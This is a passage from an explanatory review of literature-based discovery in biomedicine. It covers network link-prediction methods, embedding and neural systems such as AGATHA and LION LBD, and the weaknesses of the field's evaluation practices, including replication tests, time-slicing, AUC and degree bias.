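However, users can catch these errors quickly. *EpiphaNet* (Cohen, Whitfield and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that displays predications as a network. A user who doubts a link can click on it and see every sentence that SemRep extracted it from. Checking a chain can then take a minute or two, whereas a co-occurrence link gives the user only a set of papers, with no claim to check. EpiphaNet also offers general associations based on how concepts are distributed across MEDLINE, which can suggest links that SemRep missed. Hristovski and colleagues likewise recommended combining the two approaches for the near future.

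A correct chain can still be trivial. Preiss gives the example of a product that contains an ingredient known to treat a disease. The link from the product to the disease is then obvious without a computer.

SemRep is also limited by its list of relations. Apart from comparisons and statements that one thing is a kind of another, it has 25 relations, and each joins one subject to one object, with no place for a dose or a patient group. In the veterinary example, SemRep drops "most commonly" and puts the cattle in a separate statement, so a user who finds "urinary tract infection CAUSES pyelonephritis" has to read the original sentence to learn which animals it was about. In another of Kilicoglu and colleagues' examples, a phrase about the contribution of stem cells to kidney repair becomes "stem cells AFFECTS wound healing". This omits the kidney. It also omits that the cells help, which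 a discovery pattern would need.

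## What changed when hidden links became a prediction problem on a network?

The table M that Preiss and colleagues used, with a 1 for every linked pair of concepts, also describes a network. Each concept is a node, and each 1 is an edge between two nodes. A discovery is then a missing edge that should be there. Social network researchers already had methods for a similar problem, predicting which strangers will become friends or which scientists will become co-authors. LBD researchers began to use these methods in the early 2010s.

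Katukuri, Xie and colleagues (2012), in *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling*, built a network of this kind from MEDLINE abstracts published between 1990 and 2010. They wanted to find pairs of concepts that had no direct link yet but "will be directly connected in the future". Kastrin, Rindflesch and Hristovski (2014), in *Link prediction in a MeSH co-occurrence network*, proposed a similar approach for MeSH headings, to complement existing LBD methods. The ABC model is meant to do something slightly different, which is to pick out links worth examining. The two aims conflict when a useful link is never published.

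### Common neighbours and Adamic–Adar

Suppose a network has five concepts: fish oil, aspirin, Raynaud's disease, blood viscosity and platelet aggregation. Papers link blood viscosity to fish oil and Raynaud's, and platelet aggregation to fish oil, Raynaud's and aspirin. (The real literature has more links among these five.) Five of the ten possible pairs have an edge, and the other five are candidates for hidden links.

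The simplest score is common neighbours, the number of nodes that have an edge to both members of a pair:

CN(x, y) = |N(x) ∩ N(y)|

Here N(x) is the set of nodes with an edge to x. The Adamic–Adar score uses the same neighbours but gives less weight to those with many edges:

AA(x, y) = Σ 1 / ln |N(z)|, where z runs over the nodes in N(x) ∩ N(y)

Platelet aggregation has three edges, so it contributes 1/ln 3 = 0.91. Blood viscosity, fish oil and Raynaud's have two edges each, so each contributes 1/ln 2 = 1.44.

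| Missing link | Shared neighbours | Common neighbours | Adamic–Adar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity and platelet aggregation | Fish oil, Raynaud's | 2 | 2.89 |
| Fish oil and Raynaud's | Blood viscosity, platelet aggregation | 2 | 2.35 |
| Aspirin and Raynaud's | Platelet aggregation | 1 | 0.91 |
| Aspirin and fish oil | Platelet aggregation | 1 | 0.91 |
| Aspirin and blood viscosity | None | 0 | 0 |

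For fish oil and Raynaud's, the shared neighbours are the B terms, so the common-neighbours score is the same as the ABC model's count of linking terms. Preiss and colleagues got the same number by multiplying M by itself. Adamic–Adar adds a discount for very general B terms, which are a poor reason to connect two concepts. But the discount is gentle, since a B term with ten edges contributes 0.43 and one with 10,000 edges still contributes 0.11.

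The highest-scoring pair in the table is blood viscosity and platelet aggregation, two of Swanson's bridges. The formulas score every pair the same way, regardless of what kinds of things the nodes are. The two aspirin links both score 0.91, but one suggests a treatment for Raynaud's and the other connects two substances that inhibit platelet aggregation. A user who wants treatments still has to filter the list by semantic type.

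Kastrin and colleagues compared four such formulas in *Link Prediction on a Network of Co-occurring MeSH Terms* (2016). Adamic–Adar did best, with an AUC of 0.76, and common neighbours came second. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that became linked scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Combining all four formulas in a random forest, a method that pools the votes of many decision trees, raised the AUC to 0.87. On average, a pair that became linked would still rank below 13% of the pairs that did not, or 130,000 out of a million.

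### Where the negative examples come from

A random forest needs examples of pairs that became linked and pairs that did not. Katukuri and colleagues got both without asking an expert, by comparing snapshots of the network from two consecutive periods. They collected pairs that had no edge in the earlier snapshot. Those with an edge in the later snapshot became positive examples, and the rest became negative examples. The program then learned to tell the two groups apart using only information from the earlier snapshot.

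The negative examples in this scheme are pairs that nobody has published on *yet*. If the earlier snapshot ended in 1980 and the later one in 1985, fish oil and Raynaud's would be a negative example, and the program would learn to give low scores to similar pairs. Such mistakes are rare because nearly all unlinked pairs are worthless. They hardly affect a program's overall score, but they are concentrated among the pairs LBD is supposed to find.

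Some of the measures that Katukuri and colleagues gave the program also favour links that are easy to publish. One divides the number of authors who have written about both concepts by the number who have written about either. This helps predict publications, because someone who knows both subjects may well write a paper that connects them, but a pair of isolated literatures like those Swanson looked for would score close to zero. Another measure counts only paths whose intermediate concepts have the same semantic type as one of the two ends. It would exclude the path from fish oil to Raynaud's through blood viscosity, because blood viscosity is neither a substance nor a disease.

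### Embeddings and triples

Later programs replaced hand-picked measures with a learned embedding for each concept, a list of numbers that summarises its position in the network. Gordon and Dumais had represented terms in a similar way in 1998, but they derived their lists from a table of terms and records rather than from a network's edges. The later programs started with random numbers and adjusted them until linked pairs of concepts scored higher than unlinked pairs. Two concepts that share no neighbours can still end up with similar lists if their neighbours are similar.

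If the edges have labels such as TREATS or INHIBITS, the network is a knowledge graph, and filling in its missing parts is called knowledge graph completion. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) describes two versions of the task. A program can score a complete triple, such as "fish oil TREATS Raynaud's disease", or fill a gap, as in "? TREATS Raynaud's disease". The second version is open discovery with a specified relation.

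TransE, one of the simplest methods, treats a relation as a step from one concept to another. Its score for a triple with head h, relation r and tail t is

score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The bars stand for distance, so the best possible score is 0. Suppose fish oil has the embedding (1, 2) and TREATS has (3, 1), which add up to (4, 3). If Raynaud's is at (4, 2), it is one unit away and the triple scores −1. If migraine is at (8, 3), it is four units away and the triple scores −4, so fish oil looks like a better treatment for Raynaud's than for migraine. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

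The relation has its own embedding, so the program can give "strychnine CAUSES muscle spasm" a high score and "strychnine TREATS muscle spasm" a low one. But a single step is a crude model of a relation. Magnesium treats both migraine and constipation, and both triples could score 0 only if the two conditions had identical embeddings. Sybrandt, Tyagin and colleagues (2020) make a related objection in *AGATHA*, that with as many relation types as SemRep has, the method removes much of the useful variation between concepts.

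The formula also doesn't include B. Fish oil may be near the right position because papers link it to blood viscosity, but the user sees only the −1.

### From a path to a score

Two systems from the same group at Clemson University show the change most clearly. For *MOLIERE*, Sybrandt, Shtutman and Safro (2017) built a network with 24.6 million nodes, most of them papers, and 989 million edges. The user enters two concepts, and the program finds the shortest path between them, usually three to six nodes long. It then collects about 1,300 papers near the path and runs a topic model, which sorts their vocabulary into 20 groups of words that tend to appear together. The user has to infer the possible connection from these groups. An early version also had a node for each semantic type, so the shortest path between two diseases could run through "disease or syndrome", which showed only that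 both were diseases.

The researchers tested MOLIERE on papers up to the end of 2009, looking for the role of DDX3, a protein known from HIV research, in the spread of cancer. MOLIERE's topics included "cell adhesion factor" and "focal adhesion kinase", and the researchers concluded that it could have predicted DDX3's involvement. However, they had paired DDX3 with 9,905 concepts selected because their names contained words such as "adhesion" and "cancer". A path that ends at an adhesion concept will pass near papers on adhesion whatever DDX3 does, so these phrases are weak evidence for their conclusion.

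A test on the antidepressant venlafaxine did include a comparison between two serotonin receptor genes. Phrases about depression were prominent in the results for HTR1A and nearly absent for HTR2A. But researchers had thought that both genes affect depression, so it isn't clear that the difference is evidence that MOLIERE works.

AGATHA, the 2020 successor, has a larger network, with 184 million nodes and 12.3 billion edges, and gives each node an embedding of up to 512 numbers. A neural network takes a pair of concepts, along with 15 sampled predications about each, and returns a score between 0 and 1. It learned from published SemRep predications because no collection of attempted hypotheses, including the failures, was available. For each published pair, it also saw 40 negative examples of two kinds:

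- Ten "scrambles", each consisting of two random concepts with random predications attached. These are easy to spot because the predications don't belong to the concepts.
- Thirty "swaps", each consisting of two random concepts with their own predications. To reject these, the network has to learn which concepts go together.

Sybrandt and colleagues trained AGATHA on papers from before 2015 and tested it on links that appeared later. AGATHA had an AUC of 0.901, compared with 0.718 for MOLIERE on the same abstracts, and a query took milliseconds instead of minutes. The group had already compared more than 40,000 human genes with one HIV-related brain disease, but the faster queries made it feasible to rank every possible pair between two large sets of concepts.

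The high AUC depended partly on easy negative examples. In a harder test, AGATHA ranked pairs within one category, such as genes and cell functions, and its AUC in the 20 categories was between 0.61 and 0.72. Five of its top ten links between genes and cell functions appeared in later papers. It did worse on links between drugs and diseases, the category closest to fish oil and Raynaud's. None of its top ten links there appeared in later papers, and only 14 of its top 100 did.

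Because biomedical researchers need to understand a prediction before they act on it, Sybrandt and colleagues recommend using the score to make a shortlist, then running a slower search like MOLIERE's to find a path and relevant sentences for each shortlisted pair. This is sensible, since nobody could read the paths for 40,000 genes. But the path and the score come from different procedures, so the path doesn't explain why the pair ranked highly. A reader who finds the path unconvincing can't tell whether the score had a better basis.

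### Five cancer discoveries

*LION LBD* (Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues, 2018) kept the B terms visible. This system for cancer biology has about 195,000 nodes and 12.8 million edges, and each edge connects two concepts that appear in the same sentence. The user can click on any edge to read the sentences.

The team tested LION LBD on five recent discoveries in cancer research, chosen from an initial 50, that laboratory researchers had made without the system. One condition was that each of the two known links in a chain appeared in at least 100 papers, so these cases don't show how the system would do with a link that only one or two papers report. The team also used five of Swanson and Smalheiser's finds, but had to leave out fish oil and Raynaud's because fish oil didn't fit any category the system recognised.

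Pyysalo and colleagues tested 48 ranking methods, using only papers from at least five years before each discovery. In open discovery, the median rank of the correct answer in the cancer cases ranged from 15 to more than 118,000, depending on the method. The best method for these cases scored each path by the co-occurrence count of its weaker link, then added up the scores. A different method had the best median rank for Swanson and Smalheiser's discoveries, 5, but its median rank for the cancer cases was 125. Someone with a new problem would therefore not know which method to choose. The default setting was a reasonable compromise, with median ranks of 29 for the cancer cases and 6 for Swanson and Smalheiser's discoveries.

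The team also looked at 50 other suggestions from open discovery and judged 17 to be potential new links. The most common problem with the rest was that experts already knew of the connection, although the network had no edge for it.

In a separate case, the team used closed discovery to ask whether arsenic raises levels of the protein autotaxin. The strongest B term was the gene Nrf2. The one paper connecting it to autotaxin reported that a product of autotaxin *increases* Nrf2, which is the reverse of what a simple chain from arsenic through Nrf2 to autotaxin would require. Because the user could read that paper, the team knew this before they ran an experiment on cells. The experiment confirmed that arsenic raises autotaxin but did not establish that it does so through Nrf2.

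Crichton, Baker and colleagues then tried four neural network designs on the same data in *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* (2020). All four use embeddings of the nodes. Two score each link separately and then combine the scores, as LION LBD does. The third, for closed discovery, joins the embeddings of A, B and C and scores the whole path at once. The fourth, for open discovery, stacks all the paths between two concepts and produces one score for the pair. The table compares the best result from co-occurrence statistics with the best from the neural designs. Lower ranks are better.

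| Test | Mean rank, co-occurrence | Mean rank, neural | Median rank, co-occurrence | Median rank, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed discovery, five cancer cases | 214.8 | 48.7 | 56 | 36.4 |
| Open discovery, five cancer cases | 60.2 | 31.1 | 15 | 12.2 |
| Open discovery, five Swanson and Smalheiser cases | 2,199.8 | 1,013.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Open discovery, all ten cases | 1,634.4 | 522.2 | 11.5 | 14.9 |

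The neural designs had better mean ranks throughout, but plain counting had the best median over all ten cases. Crichton and colleagues prefer the mean because it includes a method's worst failures. But they also write that a user will hardly care whether an answer ranks 200th or 900th, and differences that far down the list dominate the mean. The neural results are also somewhat inflated, because they checked each model against the test case every five rounds of training and reported its best performance.

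Their larger test avoided this problem by using separate data to choose the model. It drew on BioGRID, a database of gene and protein interactions that curators collect from published experiments. For each protein, the researchers checked as many of the model's top suggestions as the protein had gained new partners after the cut-off, so a protein with ten new partners was scored on the model's top ten. On average, only 4.73% of these suggestions matched a later entry, though this was nearly twice the 2.47% for the best co-occurrence method.

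### Predicting the linking concept

Crichton's closed-discovery model can evaluate a path only after someone has supplied all three concepts. The model in Cuffy and McInnes's *Predicting implicit concept embeddings for singular relationship discovery replication* (2025) instead takes the embeddings of the two end concepts and outputs a list of numbers that estimates the embedding of the missing middle concept, B. The program then ranks known concepts by how close they are to this estimate and gives the user a list of named B terms.

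They tested it on the same five cancer discoveries, in which most concepts are genes or proteins. The ranks below are averages over three ways of combining the inputs.

| The two ends | Linking concept | Candidates | Rank, 2025 model | Rank, Crichton's model | Rank, Cuffy and McInnes's 2023 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-κB and adenoma | Bcl-2 | 2,294 | 4.8 | 26.0 | 19.3 |
| NOTCH1 and C/EBPβ | Senescence | 654 | 109.7 | 8.9 | 195.4 |
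| IL-17 and MKP-1 | p38α | 425 | 36.5 | 151.3 | 17.9 |
| Nrf2 and pancreatic cancer | Reactive oxygen species | 444 | 99.3 | 131.0 | 285.9 |
| CXCL12 and thyroid cancer | Senescence | 1,049 | 210.3 | 249.7 | 198.1 |

The new model was best in two of the five cases, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the three models. With so few cases, the test could detect only a very large difference. The model did learn to rank correct concepts above random ones. Among nearly 30,000 concepts, the correct ones had average ranks between 5 and 350, while the middle concepts of randomly generated triples had average ranks of roughly 10,000 to 15,000.

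This design restores the B term but doesn't explain how it links the other two concepts. The user learns that senescence may connect CXCL12 with thyroid cancer but still has to find out how. The model also produces only one estimate for each pair, even when several B terms would be good answers. For fish oil and Raynaud's, these include blood viscosity and vascular reactivity, and an estimate that falls between the two might be closest to a third, useless concept.

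### What people study and what they should study

The best-known use of embeddings for discovery came from materials science. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained Word2vec on 3.3 million abstracts. Word2vec learns to predict the words that appear near a given word, and in the process gives each word an embedding, in this case a list of 200 numbers. Materials with similar uses get similar embeddings because researchers describe them in similar terms.

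The researchers were looking for thermoelectric materials, which turn differences in temperature into electricity. They ranked materials by how well their embeddings matched the one for "thermoelectric", then removed any that had already appeared in an abstract with that word or a related one. To test the method on past research, they retrained it on abstracts from before each of 18 cut-off years. Materials in the top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. CuGaTe₂, which is among the best thermoelectrics known, ranked in the top five based on abstracts from before 2009, and researchers reported it in 2012.

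A person can partly trace these predictions. CsAgGa₂Se₄ ranked highly because it was associated with words such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", and many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides. These words play a similar role to B terms, though they indicate a material's family more than how well it would work. A material's embedding is also the same in every sentence, as *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry* (2023) points out, so it can't capture that a material performs well only at high temperatures.

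Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab's news service that the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". But the historical test counted a material as a success only if people went on to study it. Two of the other top-five materials from 2009 took another eight or nine years to attract attention, and nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019. Those two contain toxic or expensive elements, which is a good reason to avoid them, but an excellent material that everyone had overlooked would also have counted as a failure.

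Tshitoyan and colleagues also tested their predictions in a way that did not depend on what people published. Physicists had already calculated the power factor, an important part of thermoelectric performance, for thousands of materials. The top ten predictions had an average power factor of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all the unstudied candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. This is better evidence that the suggestions were worth studying. Biomedical LBD has no equivalent test, because no quick calculation can predict how well a drug will work in patients.

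Researchers therefore mostly trained and tested biomedical systems on what appeared in print. Crichton's open-discovery model learned to estimate how often two concepts appear in the same sentence. Publication is a reasonable guide to merit, since scientists try to choose promising questions, but it also depends on funding and fashion. A program that perfectly predicted the next five years of publications would list only links that researchers were going to find anyway, and could save them at most five years. It would give a low score to a good treatment that nobody was going to think of.

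## How accurate were the predictions, and what did accuracy mean?

A prediction about a link that nobody has studied can't be scored directly, because there is no answer to compare it with. LBD developers therefore used indirect tests. They checked whether a program could recover an old discovery, whether its suggestions turned up in later papers, whether it ranked the links found in later papers above random pairs, and whether an expert found its suggestions convincing. The same method can rank near last on one test and first on another.

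### Recovering known discoveries

In a replication test, the researcher gives the program only papers from before a known discovery, enters the problem and looks for the known answer in the results. For migraine, the program succeeds if it suggests magnesium, and the higher magnesium ranks, the better. The test is easy to set up. *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems* (Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt, 2008) points out that Swanson's papers supply the cut-off date, the correct A and a list of correct B terms.

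Replicating a known discovery shows that the older papers contained enough information for the program to find that link, but not whether its other suggestions are any good. When Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's LitLinker replicated the migraine discovery, it returned 545 candidate terms, and the replication would have been just as successful if 544 of them had been worthless.

There are also very few discoveries to replicate. *The effect of word sense disambiguation accuracy on literature based discovery* reports finding fewer than ten. If developers test a program on five of them, one that recovers only 55% of discoveries in the long run would still recover all five about one time in 20, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. A perfect score is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the five cases are not a random sample. Most of them come from Swanson and Smalheiser, who were looking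 for the same A–B–C pattern as the program.

Knowing the answer in advance influenced Lindsay and Gordon's choice of B terms, and it can also influence how researchers set filters and thresholds. Crichton and colleagues warn that a program tuned to a handful of discoveries may not work on others. This may have happened with Arrowsmith, which Swanson and Smalheiser had tested on some of their own discoveries. It failed to recognise the links between arginine and somatomedin C, which Swanson had also discovered. Thilakaratne and colleagues treat this as proof of overfitting. One failure is weak evidence for that, though many claims of success also rest on only one or two cases. In 2025 Cuffy and McInnes still described replicating known discoveries as the most common way to evaluate a new system.

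### Scoring against later papers

Time-slicing checks a program's predictions against later papers instead of famous discoveries. BITOLA's developers tried this in 2001. They ran their program on papers from 1990 to 1995, with multiple sclerosis as the disease to investigate, then looked for its suggestions in papers from 1996 to 1999.

In the usual version, a concept counts as correct if it first appears with C after the cut-off date. Developers can then score the suggestions by precision and recall. Another common score is precision at k, the precision among the top k suggestions.

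Suppose a program suggests 500 substances for a disease, and 40 new substances appear with the disease in later papers. If 20 substances are on both lists, precision is 20/500, or 4%, and recall is 20/40, or 50%. If three of the program's top ten are among the 20, precision at 10 is 30%. A user who reads only the first page of results will care most about precision at 10.

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt turned time-slicing into a general procedure. They began in 2006 with three diseases and 21 months of later papers. In *A new evaluation methodology for literature-based discovery systems* (2009), they used the procedure to compare different systems' methods for finding and ranking links, which they said no existing test could do. According to Thilakaratne and colleagues, this study used 100 starting concepts, and one of its scores averaged precision over eleven levels of recall. The cut-off date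 was 1 January 2000. The simplest ranking method, a count of linking terms, performed best.

Henry and McInnes rebuilt the test in *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery* (2019), using the same cut-off and 200 starting concepts that included drugs, other substances, diseases and symptoms. They paired each one with every other concept in their vocabulary and removed the pairs that had already appeared together. About one in 1,100 of the remaining pairs (0.089%) appeared together later. Ranking pairs by their number of linking terms again worked best, and it was the only method with high precision near the top of its list.

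This is good evidence that the count predicts which concepts will appear together, but many of those appearances are not discoveries. Henry and McInnes's correct answers included the pair "cicatrix of tonsil" (a scar) and "age differences". *The effect of word sense disambiguation accuracy* counted pairs of concepts that first appeared together in a title after 2005 as "new published knowledge", and got 2,320,301 of them from 6,858,042 abstracts. That is about one for every three abstracts, a far higher rate than that of actual discoveries in medicine.

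Stricter sources of answers help, but they still include trivial pairs. Preiss used relations that people had entered in the UMLS by hand, and one new pair was a miconazole cream and "miconazole product". Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt had suggested keeping only links from diseases to chemicals, drugs and genes. This rule cut one of Preiss's answer lists from 24,772 pairs to 649.

Co-occurrence also doesn't depend on a paper's findings, so fish oil would have counted as a correct prediction for Raynaud's disease after the Albany trial even if the patients who took it had got worse.

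As in the thermoelectrics test, a good suggestion that nobody takes up in time counts as a mistake. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt therefore call the measured precision a lower bound. This is right if "correct" means the two concepts will eventually appear together in print. If "correct" means the link is a worthwhile discovery, the trivial pairs can make precision look too high, and the measured figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

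### True pairs against random pairs

Many developers of network methods preferred a single score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a true pair ranks above a false one. The curve plots the share of true pairs found against the share of false pairs included as a user moves down the ranking. A pair usually still counted as true if it appeared in later papers, and the false pairs were often a random sample of the rest.

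AUC does not depend on how rare true pairs are. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it can give a user entirely the wrong impression. Suppose two programs each rank 100,000 candidates, of which 100 are true links:

- Program 1 spreads the 100 true links evenly through its top 20,000 candidates.
- Program 2 puts 50 true links in its top 100 and spreads the other 50 evenly through the next 40,000.

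| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected true links in the top 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Precision at 100 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Recall within the top 20,000 | 100% | About 75% |

In Program 1, the average true link has about 10,000 false ones above it. That is only 10% of the false links, so the AUC is 0.90, but someone who reads the top 100 suggestions has only about an even chance of seeing a single true one. Program 2 is a hundred times better for this reader and has the same AUC. (Program 1 would be the better choice for someone who could screen 20,000 candidates automatically.)

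Testing on equal numbers of true and false pairs can also make precision misleading. Suppose the developers of Program 1 test it on the 100 true links and 100 random false ones, and accept any pair that it ranks in the top 20,000 of the full list. They accept all 100 true links and about 20 false ones, so precision is 83%. If they apply the same cutoff to the full list, they accept 100 true links and 19,900 false ones, so precision is 0.5%.

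The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of the methods. Henry and McInnes tried a method that compares everything that appears with A to everything that appears with C. It was only slightly better than random on their rebuilt time-slicing test, but it had the highest AUC of all the methods, 0.907, on a balanced test with 4,319 links from later papers and 4,319 random pairs. They couldn't tell whether such results came from biases in the tests or real differences between the methods.

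### Much-studied concepts

One of those biases comes from how random pairs are drawn. A concept's degree is its number of edges in the network. A concept with 1,000 edges is 1,000 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen edge as a concept with one edge, but both are equally likely to be picked when concepts are drawn at random. As *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024) explains, the true pairs in a standard test therefore tend to involve concepts with many edges, and the random pairs tend to involve concepts with few. A program can tell true pairs from random ones by degree alone, without any information about how the two concepts might be related.

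Henry and McInnes found that the A concepts in the later links of Sybrandt and colleagues' balanced test had already appeared with 10,312 other concepts on average, compared with 2,152 for those in the random pairs. A simple count of linking terms had an AUC of 0.883 on this test, higher than the 0.834 for Sybrandt's best combination of embeddings and topic models. The simple count probably benefited because a well-connected concept shares linking terms with almost everything. The test was also flawed because more than half of its "new" links were between concepts that had already appeared together in MEDLINE.

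Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, measured how far degree alone can go. They shuffled a network by repeatedly picking two edges, such as a–b and c–d, and replacing them with a–d and c–b. Each node keeps its degree but loses its particular partners. The share of shuffled networks that contain a given edge is the probability of that edge based on degree alone. They also give an approximation:

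P = uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

Here u and v are the degrees of the two nodes, and m is the number of edges in the network. In an invented network of 1,000 links between drugs and the diseases they treat, P is 53% for a drug with 20 uses and a disease with 30 treatments, and 0.6% for a drug with two uses and a disease with three treatments. The formula uses no information about what the drugs do.

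Zietz and colleagues tested this baseline on 20 biomedical networks of genes, drugs, diseases and the like. They hid 30% of each network's edges and predicted them from the node degrees in the remaining network. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20. An LBD program with an AUC of 0.9 may therefore have learned little beyond which concepts are popular. These networks were not time-sliced collections of papers, so the baseline for an LBD test could be higher or lower, and developers need to calculate it for each test.

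A protein can have a high degree because it has been studied heavily or because it really does interact with many others. To separate the two explanations, Zietz and colleagues took degrees from a protein network based partly on published papers and used them to predict the edges of a second network. That network came from systematic, large-scale experiments in which proteins were not chosen for a particular hypothesis. The AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. In a similar test on gene regulation, it was 0.59. Popularity was thus useful for predicting the missing parts of a network but much less useful for predicting what a less selective experiment would find, which is the problem LBD is supposed to help with.

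A fairer test uses false pairs whose concepts are as well connected as those in the true pairs. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality* (2026) reports that this change lowers the average AUC of a score based only on degree from 0.77 to 0.51 across eight networks, not all of them biomedical.

Network methods can detect more than popularity. Zietz and colleagues also calculated the Adamic–Adar score on a protein network and on shuffled versions of it. The score performed much better on the real network, so the particular connections contributed information that the degrees did not. The useful figure is how much a method improves on the degree baseline, which an AUC quoted alone doesn't show.

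### Asking an expert

Of the four methods, only expert judgement has someone examine the argument for a link. In a 2003 study by Weeber and colleagues, a medical researcher with a background in pharmacology and immunology assessed possible new uses for the drug thalidomide. For each disease, the researcher read sentences linking thalidomide to B terms and sentences linking those B terms to the disease. The team ended up with four diseases, including chronic hepatitis C and myasthenia gravis, which causes muscle weakness.

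This took several one-hour sessions over two weeks, which is reasonable for one drug but too slow for testing a program on hundreds of problems. The judge was also a member of the team. Thilakaratne and colleagues found that such evaluations typically use one or two experts, so a different expert might well give different answers. Physicians disagree even on the easier question of how closely two medical terms are related. In one of the data sets that Henry and McInnes used, the average correlation between physicians' ratings was only 0.68, even though its creators had selected the pairs for high agreement.

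An expert's involvement does not guarantee that anyone has checked the final suggestions. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt describe a study in which a medical researcher read papers on turmeric and chose 27 B terms, while the program, Manjal, chose 26 of its own. The developers ran Manjal on each list and treated the A terms it produced from the researcher's list as the correct answers. The score therefore measures how closely Manjal's results from its own B terms matched its results from the researcher's. It doesn't measure whether turmeric would help with any of the diseases on either list.

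Experts can also be wrong about whether a link is new. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's 2006 paper, which included the three-disease test, presented three discoveries in detail. In 2007, Ronald Kostoff showed in a letter to the journal that they were already known. Erwan Moreau (2023) recounts this in *Literature-based discovery: addressing the issue of the subpar evaluation methodology*, and notes that the reviewers had presumably checked the cases too. An automatic check of thousands of links will miss some earlier work, since even a careful study of three did.

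### "Built on sand"

Problems like these lead Moreau to argue that the field is "built on sand" because it never developed an appropriate way to evaluate its systems. For three decades, developers had mostly tested them on the same few discoveries. He compares this to testing a treatment on a few patients, which nobody would accept as conclusive.

Moreau considers time-slicing a great improvement, but says that it measures how well a system predicts co-occurrences, most of which are uninformative. For example, the subject headings for Ebolavirus and professional burnout appear together in MEDLINE, so a program that had predicted this pair would get credit for a discovery. Moreau attributes the pair to chance, though the papers seem more likely to be about health workers exhausted during an Ebola outbreak. The example supports his argument either way, because neither explanation involves a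 hidden link between the virus and a psychological condition.

The main defence of time-slicing is that nobody knows which discoveries remain to be made, so every test has to use a substitute for them. Time-slicing at least tests different programs on the same questions, covers many starting concepts and doesn't require the developers to know the answers beforehand. Moreau accepts much of this, and wants journals to require time-slicing until something better is available.

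Trivial co-occurrences often involve very common concepts, such as "elderly", which Moreau gives as an example with Alzheimer's disease. A program that favours common concepts will therefore collect more accidental successes, whereas random noise in the answers would lower every program's score without favouring any of them. Time-slicing can show that one program predicts later papers better than another, but the better predictor may not be better at finding discoveries.

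Moreau's charge is strongest against papers that claim general success from two or three replications. It is less fair to the large time-slicing studies, which established something, but less than the word "discovery" suggests.

### New benchmarks

Moreau, with Hardiman and colleagues, went on to build a list of past discoveries that could replace raw co-occurrences in time-slicing (*Mining impactful discoveries from the biomedical literature*, 2024). They assume that an important discovery leads to a surge of papers about the link. Their preferred method smooths the yearly paper counts by averaging them over five years. For each pair of MeSH headings, A and C, it then multiplies the share of A's papers that also concern C by the share of C's papers that also concern A, and looks for an exceptionally large jump in this product from one year to the next.

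Filtering out general concepts and obvious pairs left 108,794 co-occurring pairs, and the method kept 9,092 of them. One is the link between spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and oligonucleotides, short strands of genetic material. Both terms had been in the data since 1951, but the surge came in 2016, when an oligonucleotide drug succeeded in a clinical trial. On average, a surge came 7.6 years after a pair first appeared together, so the first shared paper is often a poor guide to when a link became important.

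Moreau and colleagues also checked the method against 12 well-known discoveries about neurodegenerative diseases, and it identified the approximate year for eight of them. That was the best result from 36 combinations of settings, all tried on the same 12 discoveries, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

The list leaves out any pair that appears together in fewer than 100 papers. Moreau and colleagues concede that researchers may be most likely to overlook rare links, and so LBD could help most with those. A program could score well on this benchmark by predicting which subjects will become popular. Still, the list's 9,092 dated links far outnumber the handful of discoveries used in replication tests, and it should be much cleaner than a list of all co-occurrences.

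*BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for systems based on large language models. It has 177 test cases about diabetes, all first published in 2024 in highly ranked journals. Each case states one of 12 relations between two concepts, such as "treat" or "cause". The system receives the two concepts and has to propose the relation and describe the hypothesis, so it gets no credit just for pairing them. But every pair turned out to have a published link, so the benchmark can't show whether a system would have picked those pairs out of millions, or how often it would invent a relation between two concepts that have none.

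### What "accurate" can mean

An LBD system can fairly be called accurate if it ranks pairs of concepts that researchers will soon publish on higher than pairs that they won't. Many systems did this much better than chance. To show that such a system is also useful, its developers would need to report its precision near the top of a realistic list, and how far it beats a baseline that ranks pairs only by how well connected each concept is.

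Even those figures would not give the probability that a suggested link is true. If 5% of a program's top suggestions appear in later papers, one picked at random has about a 5% chance of appearing in print within a similar period, but the paper may report that A has no effect on C.

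## Could scientists check the predicted links, and did they use them?

Even a program with a good accuracy score leaves a scientist to decide whether to believe one particular link. That takes three separate checks:

- Checking the sources: do the A–B and B–C papers report what the program attributes to them?
- Checking novelty: has anyone already published the link from A to C?
- Testing the link: does A really affect C?

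A search on sildenafil (Viagra) and Parkinson's disease shows how much these checks differ in difficulty.

### Sildenafil and Parkinson's disease

John Goudreau, a neurologist at Michigan State University, received a flyer from Pfizer inviting physicians to propose research on other disorders that its drug sildenafil might help. According to Smalheiser and colleagues, he ran a two-node search in Arrowsmith and immediately found a promising B term in cyclic GMP, a signalling molecule inside cells. Sildenafil raises cyclic GMP in many types of cell, and cyclic GMP protects nerve cells in several laboratory models. Goudreau wrote a proposal, and Pfizer funded it.

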